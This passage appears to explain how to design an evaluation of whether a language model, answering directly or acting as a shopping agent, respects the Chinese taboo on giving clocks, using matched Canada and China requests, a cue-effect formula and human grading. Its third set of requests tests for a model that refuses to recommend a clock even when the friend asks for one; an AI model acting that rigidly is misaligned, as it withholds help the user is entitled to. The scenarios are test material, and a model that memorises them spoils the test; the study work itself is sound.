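The norm, the language, the model version and its settings stay the same throughout. The four versions where the model chooses a gift also use the same friend, occasion, items and prices, and none of them mentions luck or customs. The shopper's messages follow a script, and the agent's instructions differ from the chatbot's only in explaining how to use the site.

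With four items on offer, a model that picked at random would avoid the clock 75% of the time. The researcher therefore has to give it a reason to choose the clock. The shopper can say that the friend wants something practical for the baby's room, and the clock can be the cheapest item with the best reviews. A second set of requests is identical except that the friend lives in Canada, where the belief is much less common. The difference between the two sets measures how much the word "China" affects the choice:

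effect of the cue = share choosing the clock for Canada − share choosing the clock for China

Suppose that a model answering a single message chooses the clock for 80% of the Canadian requests and 10% of the Chinese ones, an effect of 70 percentage points. As an agent, it buys the clock for 80% and 50%, so the effect falls to 30 points. The Canadian results show that it can still use the shop, so a confusing website can't explain the change. If it had bought the clock for only 10% of both, the low figure for China would not be evidence about culture, because the model rarely bought the clock for the Canadian requests either.

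A third set of requests checks for models that apply the rule too rigidly. Here the friend in China collects clocks and has asked for one. A model that still refuses has learned about the belief but gives bad advice.

Before running these tests, the researcher should ask people of different ages and from different parts of China how they would feel about the gift. Unless nearly all of them object, a reply should fail only if it recommends the clock without mentioning the belief. The agent should be able to question the shopper before buying, and get credit if it mentions the belief then. A program can check the quiz answers and the basket. Two native speakers can mark the open answers separately, and the researcher can publish how often they disagree.

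Before the image task, the model should also name the objects in the photograph, in a separate conversation so that its answer doesn't serve as a hint. If it mistakes the clock for a picture frame, the failure is visual.

Running these requests hundreds of times would measure precisely how a model handles one belief, but the model might do well with clocks only because they are the standard example of a bad gift in China. To draw conclusions about Chinese customs in general, the researcher would need perhaps 100 norms, chosen with local people and including some that foreigners rarely discuss. The researcher would compare the formats on each norm. A smaller trial with real shoppers could then show whether the models that do best in the agent task also choose the best presents for the shoppers' friends.
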